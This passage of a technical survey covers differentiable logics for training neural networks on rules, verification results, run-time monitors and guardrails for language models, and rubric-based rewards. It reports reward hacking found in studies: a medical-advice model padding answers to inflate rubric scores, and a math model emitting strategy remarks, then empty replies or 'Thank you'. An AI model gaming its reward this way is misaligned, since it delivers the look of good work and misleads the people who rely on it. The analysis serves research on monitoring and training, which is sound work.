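| QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

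By the verifier's results, the QLL network is the most robust and the fuzzy networks are the least, the reverse of the ranking from attacks with each network's own loss. The verifier proved the rule for none of the images with the fuzzy networks and left fewer than 1% undecided, so it found a violation near almost every image. The QLL attack found nearly all of these violations too. The attacks with the fuzzy losses were too weak to find violations because a flat loss gives the search no direction in which to move.

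The QLL result is much better but also uncertain. The standard deviation across the five seeds was 23.2 points, and Marabou timed out on 30% of the images. Because an attack succeeded on about a third of the test images, the true share for which the rule holds can't be much above 68%. DL2's average is even less stable. Its mean of 10.4% and standard deviation of 21.6 points imply that one run reached about 49% and the other four had almost no proofs.

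### Clothing, thresholds and dice

Results for the other rules are more mixed. One requires the correct class's score to stay above a fixed threshold. Another requires the correct class of a clothing item to outscore every type of footwear, and the correct class of a footwear item to outscore every type of clothing. A die can't show two opposite faces at once, so one dice rule forbids predicting both. A stricter version requires predicting exactly one from each opposite pair, since every photograph shows three faces. The table gives the percentage of images with a proof. The adjustable settings of QLL and of Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic are both 5.

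| Rule | No rule | Fuzzy logics | DL2 | Varnai and Dimarogonas | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold, MNIST | 2.0 | not tested | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Score above threshold, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | not tested | 15.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Clothing and footwear | 19.0 | not tested | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Dice, never both | 12.4 | 11.8 to 12.9 | 13.5 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| Dice, exactly one | 6.2 | 2.9 to 5.9 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

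On the clothing rule, the DL2 networks withstood 99.8% of attacks that used the DL2 loss but only 61.8% of attacks that used the QLL loss. Marabou left 37% of the DL2 networks' images undecided, so the 31.0% it verified probably understates how often the rule held. Even so, the successful attacks show that the DL2 networks did much worse than the QLL networks.

On the "never both" rule, QLL did about as well as the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas, although Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL consistently beats every other logic. Their best settings reached 82.9% and 82.4% respectively, and results varied widely between runs. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks had the same accuracy, share of proofs and standard deviations as the networks trained without a rule, so the rule probably had no effect on their training.

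Every method did poorly on the "exactly one" rule. Training with QLL gave proofs for 14.7% of the 68 test photographs, or about 10, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Training with the fuzzy logics or DL2 gave fewer proofs than training without a rule. Attacks using these methods' own losses had failed on 86% to 92% of the photographs, so the attacks alone would again have wrongly suggested that training had worked.

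### Value range or connective?

The threshold rule gives the cleanest comparison in the study because it contains no "and" or "or". QLL and the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas both use t − y for it, so their results are identical. DL2 differs only by replacing negative values with 0, and on MNIST this lowers the share of proofs from 93.4% to 24.2%. Without that cutoff, the search has a gradient where the rule holds, and training continues to increase the margin by which the rule is satisfied, which makes nearby violations less likely.

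The choice of "and" matters too, at least between logics with unbounded values. On classification robustness, the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas had no proofs and QLL had 46.0%, although both score comparisons without a cutoff. Flinkow and colleagues note that the QLL gradient stays closer to the gradient of the maximum, which goes entirely to the most violated part. But on the clothing rule, the smoothest setting, p = 1, had the most proofs at 97.4%, compared with 88.0% at p = 10. The runs varied too much to show whether smoother is better, but closeness to the maximum can't be the whole explanation.

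The choice of fuzzy "and" made almost no difference. Training with the minimum, the product or the Łukasiewicz "and" adjusts very different predicates, but none of the three led to any proofs of classification robustness. The most likely reason is that Flinkow and colleagues list only R-implications as the "if-then" for these logics, and these all share the same flat region where a comparison holds. They did not test the Reichenbach or Kleene-Dienes implications. They take the fuzzy results as support for shadow-lifting, but the product "and" has that property and did no better than the others.

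They acknowledge that their experiments don't cleanly separate the effect of the value range from that of the connectives. They also have no bound that lets a developer infer from the loss how often the rule holds. Their networks are very small, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, because verification becomes much harder as networks grow. Even at this size, verification took almost nine days of computing time, compared with less than four for training.

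### Larger changes to the input

In a 2025 poster, Flinkow and colleagues show that guarantees can weaken quickly as the region grows. They trained MNIST networks on the threshold rule with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, then ran Marabou on 500 images at three region sizes. They do not specify which fuzzy logic they used.

| | Accuracy | Withstood attack | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 | Proved at 0.4 |
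|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 96.5% | 79.7% | 3 of 444 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| DL2 | 93.1% | 100% | 384 of 413 | 183 of 331 | 73 of 356 |
| Fuzzy logic | 94.9% | 100% | 368 of 397 | 157 of 301 | 27 of 293 |

The totals vary, apparently because they leave out images on which Marabou ran out of time. Without those images, the fuzzy network's verified satisfaction falls from 93% at 0.2 to 9% at 0.4, the size used in training. Counting all 500 images, it falls from 74% to 5%, and DL2's falls from 77% to 15%, although both networks had withstood every attack.

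These results also show that a fuzzy loss can produce a network that verifiably satisfies the rule for many images, at least when the rule is simple and the region is half the size used in training. The zeros in the 2026 study came from a harder rule, which compares the correct class with every other class.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes translating a rule into a loss as the weakest form of training for a property. Certified training offers stronger guarantees because it reduces a bound on the loss over the whole region, instead of the loss at the worst point a search finds. But it can usually handle only a limited range of rules, mostly about robustness, while a differentiable logic accepts almost any combination of "and", "or" and "if-then".

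## What does a truth score tell a run-time monitor?

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a system while it operates. It can use the same soft constraints as training, but it leaves the network unchanged, so it needs only a rule's truth score and not the gradient. It calculates the score from the network's estimates and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

### One threshold, different standards

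Suppose a monitor checks each chatbot reply against twenty requirements (the chatbot figures in this section are illustrative). One reply scores 0.95 on every requirement, while another scores 0.05 on one and 1 on the other nineteen.

| "And" | All twenty at 0.95 | One at 0.05, the rest at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0.05 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, all three logics flag the second reply, and all but Gödel also flag the first. Łukasiewicz ranks the first reply below the second, although the second almost certainly breaks a requirement.

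The length of the checklist causes this difference. If every requirement is at 0.95, the product score falls below 0.5 at fourteen requirements and the Łukasiewicz score at eleven. A developer who adds requirements will therefore get more alarms from replies of the same quality. With twenty requirements, the twentieth root of the product score converts 0.36 back to 0.95. A Łukasiewicz score of 0 can't be converted back, because many different sets of values produce it.

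The three scores also correspond to different assumptions about how failures overlap. Suppose each 0.95 is a calibrated probability, so that 95% of the statements with this value are true. The probability that all twenty requirements hold could then be anything from 0 to 0.95. It is 0.95, the Gödel score, if all the failures fall in the same 5% of replies. It is 0, the Łukasiewicz score, if no two failures occur in the same reply, because twenty separate 5% shares cover every reply. It is 0.36, the product score, if the failures are independent.

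### How errors in the predicates reach the score

Suppose each predicate's estimated value is within e of its correct value, and the lowest correct value is m. No estimate can be below m − e, and the estimate for the predicate whose correct value is m can't be above m + e. The minimum of the estimates is therefore within e of m, however many predicates there are. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives the same inequality for the minimum and maximum of two numbers, and uses Lipschitz bounds of this kind to show that small changes in a signal cause only small changes in a rule's score.

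Suppose each estimate is off by at most e. Under the product, replacing the correct values with the estimates one at a time changes the score at each step by that predicate's error times the product of the other values, which is at most e. The total error over n predicates is therefore at most n times e. The same bound holds for Łukasiewicz, which adds the values. If a reply fully meets all twenty requirements but the network gives each one 0.95, the minimum is off by 0.05, the product by 0.64 and Łukasiewicz by 1.

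These are worst cases, in which every error has the same sign. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum. With twenty predicates at 0.97 and random errors of up to 0.02 either way, the Łukasiewicz score could be off by 0.4 but would typically be off by about 0.05. Errors don't cancel in the minimum. When several predicates have similar values, the minimum tends to be slightly too low because it selects the most underestimated one.

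The minimum is stable, but it doesn't show how widespread a problem is. A reply with one requirement at 0.6 and the other nineteen at 1 gets the same score as a reply with all twenty at 0.6. One badly calibrated predicate can also determine every result. If the classifier for "cites a source" never goes above 0.7, even for well-sourced replies, no reply can score above 0.7, and the score won't change when another requirement drops from 1 to 0.75.

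An if-then rule can amplify errors in the truth scores of its antecedent, a, and consequent, c. If each score is off by at most e, the Kleene-Dienes formula, max(1 − a, c), is also off by at most e, while Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz can be off by up to 2e. The Gödel R-implication has no limit proportional to e because it jumps where a and c are equal. At a = c = 0.5 it gives 1, but if c drops to 0.49 it gives 0.49. Goguen is very sensitive when a is low. At a = 0.02, an error of 0.01 in c can change its score by 0.5.

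### False alarms on harmless requests

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so a monitor for "if the request is harmful, the reply refuses" mostly gets low values for both the antecedent a and the consequent c. At a = 0.02 and c = 0, the Kleene-Dienes, Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz formulas all give 0.98. The Gödel R-implication and the Goguen implication give 0, the score for a complete violation, because c is 0 and a is slightly above it.

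The earlier batch of 990 harmless exchanges and 10 violations shows what this does to a monitor:

| | Harmless exchange (a = 0.05, c = 0.02) | Violation (a = 0.6, c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Reichenbach | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Gödel R-implication | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Goguen | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the monitor raises an alarm below 0.5, Kleene-Dienes flags exactly the ten violations. Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz flag nothing, although with a threshold of 0.8 both would flag exactly the violations. The Gödel R-implication flags all 1,000 exchanges. Goguen flags the 990 harmless exchanges and misses the ten violations. No threshold works for Gödel or Goguen, because both score the harmless exchanges lower than the violations. They could work only if the monitor first discarded exchanges with a low antecedent.

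The formulas also score uncertain cases differently. At a = c = 0.5, their scores range from 0.5 to 1. A monitor using Łukasiewicz or either R-implication would report full compliance, even though the network's outputs leave it unclear whether the request is harmful or whether the reply refuses.

### Scores for behaviour over time

Monitors for robots and vehicles often use Signal Temporal Logic, whose scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Each predicate's score is a margin. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people and gets as close as 1.3 metres, the margin is 0.3. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the minimum, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over a time period, and "eventually" takes the maximum. The result is called the rule's robustness. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this min-max version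 as the most common in testing and monitoring.

Varnai and Dimarogonas call a robustness score *sound* if it is at least 0 exactly when the signal satisfies the rule. (Some papers treat a score of exactly 0 as inconclusive.) Soundness solves the threshold problem, since the threshold is 0 whether a rule has two requirements or two hundred. The size of the score is harder to interpret when a rule mixes units. If the robot's speed is also 0.2 metres per second under its limit, the score is 0.2. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin is 0.72, so the score becomes 0.3, although its sign stays the same.

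Gödel "and" and "or", with 1 − x for "not", have a similar property at 0.5. "And" takes the minimum, which is above 0.5 exactly when every part is, and "or" takes the maximum, which is above 0.5 exactly when at least one part is. Apart from ties, a Gödel monitor with a threshold of 0.5 therefore raises the same alarms as one that rounds each predicate to true or false and then applies ordinary logic. *ConceptGuard* (2025) uses the second design to block unsafe prompts to a language model. It sets a separate threshold for each of a set of learned features inside the model, then applies "and" and "or" rules to the results. Separate thresholds can correct for a classifier whose scores are always too low, but rounding discards information about near misses.

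An "always" score is the lowest margin over time, so a single violation makes it negative. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, give an example in which a robot's gripper must stay empty. Their monitor uses a pretrained vision network to compare each camera image with reference images of an empty gripper. Over four images, the margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019, so the "always" score is −0.019. This negative score correctly raises an alarm, because the gripper grasps the object in the last image. The average of the four margins is 0.026, so a monitor that used the average would have missed the violation.

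### What smoothing and averaging give up

Many researchers replace the minimum with a smoother function because they want to optimise a robot's behaviour as well as monitor it. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2021) compares six robustness scores. The only unsound one uses log-sum-exp, which can make "and" too strict and "or" too lenient, as in Quantitative Linear Logic.

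The smooth "and" of n margins can be as much as (log n)/k below their minimum, where k controls how closely it follows the minimum. If a robot keeps a margin of 0.3 at each of 100 time steps and k is 10, the score is 0.3 − 0.46 = −0.16, a false alarm because the margin was always positive. The smooth "eventually", an "or" over time, can be positive even if the robot never reached its goal. A larger k reduces both errors, but monitoring for longer increases them.

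Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere, so every choice gives up at least one of these properties. If one part is exactly 0 and the other is positive, a sound and continuous score must be 0. So when both parts are 0, raising either one alone leaves the score at 0. If the score is smooth, raising both parts by the same small amount must then have almost no effect, but idempotence requires the score to rise by that amount.

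Scores that use averages can be sound and still mislead. One such score takes a geometric mean when every requirement holds and averages the violations when any requirement fails. With one margin of 1 and five of 10, it is about 7.3, although a change of just over 1 in a single signal would break the rule. The minimum gives a score of 1, which is how far the margins can fall before the verdict changes. The averaged score also jumps at the boundary. With only two margins, one of them fixed at 10, it goes from just below 0 to about 2.3 as the other rises past 0, so a small measurement error can turn an apparent violation into a comfortable pass.

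A sound score can also be smooth enough for training. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses one that is differentiable almost everywhere, for rules without "or" or nested temporal operators. But a monitor that only reads the score doesn't need a gradient, so there is little reason to replace the minimum.

### When a network estimates the margins

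In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) apply the error bound for minimum and maximum to a monitor whose only input is small images. A network estimates seven quantities, such as a robot's clearance from pedestrians. They prove that the error in a rule's score is at most the largest error among the quantities the rule uses.

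Conformal prediction estimates how large the errors in the scores usually are, using held-out episodes where the true values are known. The monitor subtracts an allowance for error from each score and certifies the rule only if the result is at least 0. At a random moment in a new episode, the reduced score has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the true one.

One version of the monitor estimates the margins at each time step and then takes the minimum. Another trains the network to estimate the "always" score directly. The table shows their results in a simulated crossroad for a rule that the robot in fact always satisfied:

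| Steps that "always" looks back | Allowance, step by step | Allowance, direct | Certified, step by step | Certified, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 60.0% | 87.4% |

The minimum doesn't add errors together, but its error bound e still grows with the number of estimates it has to cover, because the largest of seventeen errors is usually bigger than the largest of two.

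The 90% guarantee is also an average over all time steps, most of which are safe. In recorded driving data from Waymo, one rule held 96% of the time. For that rule, 98.5% of the direct monitor's certificates were correct, but it certified 31.9% of the time steps at which the rule was broken, compared with 10.4% for the step-by-step monitor.

### Rules over safety classifiers

Several recent guardrails for language models combine neural predicates with logical rules. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether each predicate is true of a request and its reply. It turns the model's probabilities for the answers "True" and "False" into a truth value, then applies the rules in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language. It acts on any rule with a probability above 0.5.

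In one test, a chatbot refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The system gave 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". ProbLog multiplied the two scores to get 0.539 for over-refusal, so the system told the chatbot to answer. Taking the minimum would have given 0.621 and led to the same decision. The Łukasiewicz conjunction would have given 0.488 and left the refusal in place.

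No connective could have changed the outcome of another test, in which a user wanted someone else's official record. The system scored "the request is harmful" at only 0.060 and "the reply gives harmful instructions" at 0.107, so the violation scores far below 0.5 under every "and". Chatterji and colleagues note that the truth values are not calibrated. They also say the reply, which directed the user to the proper government office, was arguably safe, although the benchmark labels the request unsafe.

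Joining many rules with "or" causes the reverse of the long-checklist problem. If eight violation rules are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one applies is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 0.57. That is enough to trigger an alarm, even though no single rule has much support. Chatterji and colleagues therefore act on the rule with the highest probability, which amounts to using the product within each rule and the Gödel "or" between rules.

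They tested the system on 450 prompts, using another language model to assess the final replies. The chatbot complied with 22.0% of unsafe requests when unguarded, 6.0% with an ordinary language-model judge, and 0.5% with the guardrail. But the guardrail refused 14.4% of safe requests, while the judge refused 5.2%. Increasing the number of predicates from 4 to 16 reduced both kinds of error, and a further increase to 24 changed neither. They did not compare different connectives.

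*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) tests more directly how to combine scores. It uses the same safety classifiers and either takes the highest score or combines the scores through weighted rules such as "if self-harm, then unsafe". The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a score separates unsafe prompts from safe ones across all thresholds. Averaged over six datasets, the highest score achieved 0.816 and the rules achieved 0.869. Taking the highest score is stable, but here it discarded useful information about how the categories relate.

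Their method gives each possible combination of true and false categories extra weight for every rule it satisfies. A rule of the form "if this category, then unsafe" can only raise the probability of "unsafe". Suppose the classifier for "unsafe" gives 0.48 and there are ten such rules, each with a weight of 2, whose categories are all at 0.1. By their formula, the combined probability is about 0.70. Learning the weights can correct for this when the set of categories is fixed, but adding a category can shift the scores again. A measure that covers all thresholds wouldn't reveal the shift if it affected every prompt about equally.

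In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) check a web agent's action by comparing the probability if the agent takes the action with the probability if it doesn't. They allow the action if the first minus the second is at least a chosen amount. They don't use a threshold on the raw probability because they consider it unstable and likely to cause false alarms. When the chosen amount is 0, rules that hold either way cancel out. For example, an agent that does nothing vacuously satisfies the rule "if the agent deletes data, the user has confirmed it". Deleting the data also satisfies the rule if the user has confirmed, so the rule counts against deletion only when the user hasn't.

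### Counting the cases that tested the rule

A high pass rate may mean only that a rule's antecedent was rarely true. Engineers met this problem in model checking, where a program tests whether every possible behaviour of a system model satisfies a formula. For example, the formula "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" passes if a mistake in the model prevents all requests. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994. Later work broadened the idea to *vacuity*, in which a formula holds even though part of it has no effect on the result.

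Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapted the check to recorded signals. For each if-then rule, their program writes a second formula stating that the antecedent never occurs during the period when it could matter. If a recording satisfies the second formula, it passes the original rule vacuously. They applied this to simulations of a car's automatic transmission:

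| Requirement | Vacuous runs | Runs that tested it |
|---|---|---|
| No shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 | 11 |
| No shift out of first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it | 1,994 of 2,000 | 6 |
| If engine speed stays at or below 4,500, vehicle speed stays at or below 85 for the first 10 seconds | 97 of 307 | 210 |
| Vehicle speed reaches 80 within 10 seconds, and engine speed then stays at or below 4,500 | 1,996 of 2,000 | 4 |

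The last row also points to a badly written rule. The English requirement uses "and", but the formula requires only that *at some moment* in the first 10 seconds, *if* the speed is at least 80, the engine speed stays low. Any car that starts below 80 satisfies this at once. Such mistakes are common. In the same work, Dokhanchi and colleagues found that 19 of the 87 formulas they checked, which people had written from English descriptions, were contradictory, always true, redundant or vacuous.

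*Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that model checkers now detect vacuity mostly automatically, but that no equivalent exists for the handwritten tests used to decide whether an AI agent has finished a task.

A soft-constraint monitor needs the same check, and an average score is a poor substitute. In the batch of 1,000 exchanges, the average Kleene-Dienes score is 0.945, and it would rise only to 0.951 if the chatbot refused all ten harmful requests with certainty. The pass rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 99%, which is just as uninformative. A monitor should also report that the antecedent was above 0.5 in ten exchanges and that the rule failed in all ten.

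Adding up the antecedent values instead of counting the high ones would obscure this result, because the 990 harmless exchanges, at 0.05 each, would contribute 49.5 to the total and the ten harmful ones only 6. But the count relies on the harm classifier. If the classifier gives a harmful request a value of 0.1, the exchange passes the rule and is left out of the count. To find such cases, people have to label a sample of the exchanges that the monitor treats as harmless.

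## What do the operators change when the rules describe a language model's behaviour?

Developers can use a rule's score just to monitor a language model, but they also train models on such scores. Preference losses, consistency losses and reinforcement learning rewards all combine several estimates into one number, so each involves a choice of connectives, even when nobody has written down a logical rule.

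### Preference losses as if-then rules

Many chatbots learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train on these pairs without a separate reward model. In one pair from a safety dataset, the question is whether drinking brake fluid will kill you. The rejected reply just says no, and the preferred reply adds that drinking it can cause fainting and kidney damage.

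Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, work backwards from such losses to logical rules. Their predicate is "the model deems this reply valid", and its value is the model's probability for the reply, written w for the winner and l for the loser. One of the losses they translate is ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation):

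−log σ( log [ w(1 − l) / ( l(1 − w) ) ] )

The sigmoid σ turns log(A/B) into A/(A + B), so the loss is −log(A/(A + B)), with A = w(1 − l) and B = l(1 − w). Richardson and colleagues read multiplication as "and" and 1 − x as "not", so A means "the winner is valid and the loser is not" and B means "the loser is valid and the winner is not". Together, A and B cover every case in which exactly one reply is valid. ORPO is therefore a semantic loss for "if the loser is valid, the winner is valid", given that exactly one of them is valid.

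CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) uses w/(w + l). It has the same if-then rule but requires only that at least one reply is valid. It counts the case where both are valid once for the rule and once against it. Richardson and colleagues check all sixteen formulas with two predicates and prove that no single formula gives this loss under ordinary semantic loss. DPO is CPO with a frozen reference model added. Its rule becomes "if the reference deems the winner valid and the model deems the loser valid, then the reference deems the loser valid and the model deems the winner valid". Richardson and colleagues find the conditions attached to this rule hard to justify from first principles.

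Replacing probability with fuzzy logic gives another known loss. The Goguen implication turns "if the loser is valid, the winner is valid" into min(1, w/l), and its negative logarithm is max(0, log l − log w). This is the loss of RRHF, an earlier method that trains a model to rank replies as people do. The table shows the value inside the logarithm for each loss (the probabilities are illustrative):

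| | w = 0.4, l = 0.5 | w = 0.04, l = 0.05 | w = 0.5, l = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain if-then, semantic loss | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| ORPO | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| CPO | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RRHF | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

Dividing both probabilities by ten brings the plain rule close to fully true, although the model still prefers the losing reply. The conditions in ORPO and CPO largely remove this vacuous satisfaction. RRHF differs from the others in the last column because it is satisfied as soon as the winning reply is ahead, while ORPO and CPO keep widening the gap.

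Richardson and colleagues tested the plain rule on a language model with half a billion parameters. Training drove the probabilities of both replies towards zero. A reward model scored the plain rule's replies at least as high as CPO's only 46.0% of the time. A new variant with different conditions reached 52.0%, but a result that close on one small model doesn't show whether the variant is better than CPO.

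The translations are exact, apart from details that Richardson and colleagues set aside, such as the extra terms that some methods add to the loss. They show that developers had written carefully conditioned if-then rules without intending to. But "valid" means only that the model gives a reply a high probability, so the translation doesn't show that a trained model reasons with the rule or obeys it. The fuzzy version also depends on how the rule is worded. If ORPO's rule keeps its longer form, "if only the loser is valid, then only the winner is valid", the Goguen value in the first column is 0.67 instead of 0.80.

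### Training a model to agree with itself

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, start instead from explicit rules such as "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal". They ask a model questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?", take its probability of answering yes as the truth value, and apply semantic loss to the rules.

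They first trained a model with 770 million parameters on facts about seven entities and tested it on 85. When training left out the facts that appear only as consequents, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.03 for factual accuracy (F1), because the model answered "false" to almost everything. Semantic loss scored 0.96. With three quarters of all the facts available, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.97 and semantic loss 0.95, so the rules helped mainly when facts were scarce.

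A second experiment used Llama 2, with these results:

| | Facts | If-then rules | Contrapositives | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, untrained on the rules | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 70 billion parameters, untrained on the rules | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 7 billion, trained on negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 7 billion, trained on if-then rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
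| 7 billion, trained on both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The if-then score covers only rules whose antecedent is actually true, so a model can't raise it by satisfying rules vacuously. The negation score is the share of facts for which the model gives opposite answers to statements such as "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". The model trained only on if-then rules almost never gave opposite answers.

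Semantic loss is guaranteed to give a rule and its contrapositive the same value in formulas where "not A" has the value 1 − a. But a language model's answer to "an albatross is not a bird" is separate from its answer to "an albatross is a bird", and the two need not be consistent unless a rule links them. The 0.52 therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee, because even an exact probability doesn't make two equivalent sentences interchangeable for a language model.

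For the if-then training, Calanzone and colleagues also fixed the antecedent by looking up whether it was true and adding that to the rule. If the antecedent is true, the only assignment left makes both statements true, and the loss is −log a − log c. At a = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the plain rule would lower a, but this version raises both a and c, with gradients of 1.7 and 3.3. If the antecedent is false, the loss is −log(1 − a), which does not affect c. Calanzone and colleagues did not train a Llama version on the plain rule, so the benefit of fixing the antecedent is inferred from the formula.

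Rules about a model's free text are harder to train on than rules about yes-or-no answers, because each word depends on the words before it. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) approximates the rule's probability in the neighbourhood of a text the model has generated. The method reduced toxic output from GPT-2 more effectively than earlier training methods.

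Language models can also write the rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used language models to translate descriptions into rules, then trained other predictors on those rules with semantic loss. Even with correct translations, the average gain in F1 was at most 0.02. The gain on Sudoku, where the rules exclude most answers, was between 0.11 and 0.15. One faulty translation allowed only 2% of the valid answers and excluded most of the training labels.

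### Rubric scores and the choice of "and"

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a prompt, and training makes the higher-reward replies more likely. When no program can check an answer, a judge model often marks it against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to get a single reward. Either the judge marks each criterion separately and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks, or the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall score.

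A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion pay for failure on another. Suppose one reply scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8 (illustrative figures):

| | Helpful, less safe | Less helpful, safer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The average and the Łukasiewicz "and" both rank the less safe reply higher. When its value is above zero, the Łukasiewicz "and" equals the sum of the scores minus a constant, so it ranks replies in the same order as an unweighted sum. With the product, a high score on one criterion can sometimes offset a low score on another, but nothing can offset a score of 0. With the minimum, a gain on one criterion never offsets a lower score on the weakest.

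OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with training a model either to comply or to refuse, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. Human reviewers rated 90% of replies safe from the model trained with the new method, against 87% for the other model, and found its reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30%. The share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower. The experiment can't show how much the multiplication contributed, because the new method also taught the model to offer safe partial answers, and no version added the two scores instead.

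Few studies directly compare sums with other operators. The closest to a controlled test is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a small model to give medical advice. It scored the model's answers on coverage, which is how well they meet rubrics like those used in training, and on appropriateness, which is how well they meet physician-written criteria not used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
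|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to write four times as much and to make the important decision hard to find. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The reward already favoured such answers before training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria had to be met in groups, merely naming an item no longer raised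 the reward.

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without rewording the criteria. This is good evidence against adding up separate marks but weaker evidence for a strict "and", because partial credit and a single overall score did equally well. The "and" was also an instruction in English, not a formula, because the judge decided whether each group held as a whole. All these rewards still left the model below its untrained level. The effect also depends on the subject. In science, grouping the original criteria helped little, and in creative and other writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with the weighted sum.

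*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested the minimum in mathematics, using a model that scores each step of a solution. When the reward was the sum of the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. Remarks about how to approach a problem scored well, so the model being trained learned to produce them instead of solving the problems. By update 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. Rewarding a close approximation of the minimum raised the average to 49.3.

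The minimum delayed this kind of exploitation but didn't prevent it. At update 270, the model began to produce empty replies or just "Thank you", which contain no bad step. Giving it the correct answers to a tenth of the problems as an additional signal raised the average score to 53.3. The comparison also favours the minimum because only the sum can grow with every extra step, which is unrelated to trading one criterion for another. Cheng and colleagues did not test an average.

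Some developers keep the sum and add a veto. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed violation cancels the credit for everything else. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if one essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two score at least 0.5 but less than 1. A veto is a product in which one factor can only be 0 or 1, and its cutoffs can produce strange rankings. A reply that scores 0.9 on two essential criteria gets no reward, while a reply that scores 0.5 on one and 1 on the other keeps its reward. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) is more gradual. It adjusts each criterion's score for the criteria it depends on, then adds up the adjusted scores.

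### Does the connective matter if training sees only the final score?

The gradients in the earlier sections may not apply to rewards. Reinforcement learning uses one number per reply and doesn't differentiate the formula that produced it, so a connective's derivatives don't affect how the model is updated.

But the connective still determines which imperfect replies rank above others. Popular methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compare each reply's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. In the example with two replies, training with the average as the connective would make the less safe reply more likely, while training with the product would make the safer one more likely. Taking the logarithm of the product changes the size of the gaps between rewards but not their order.

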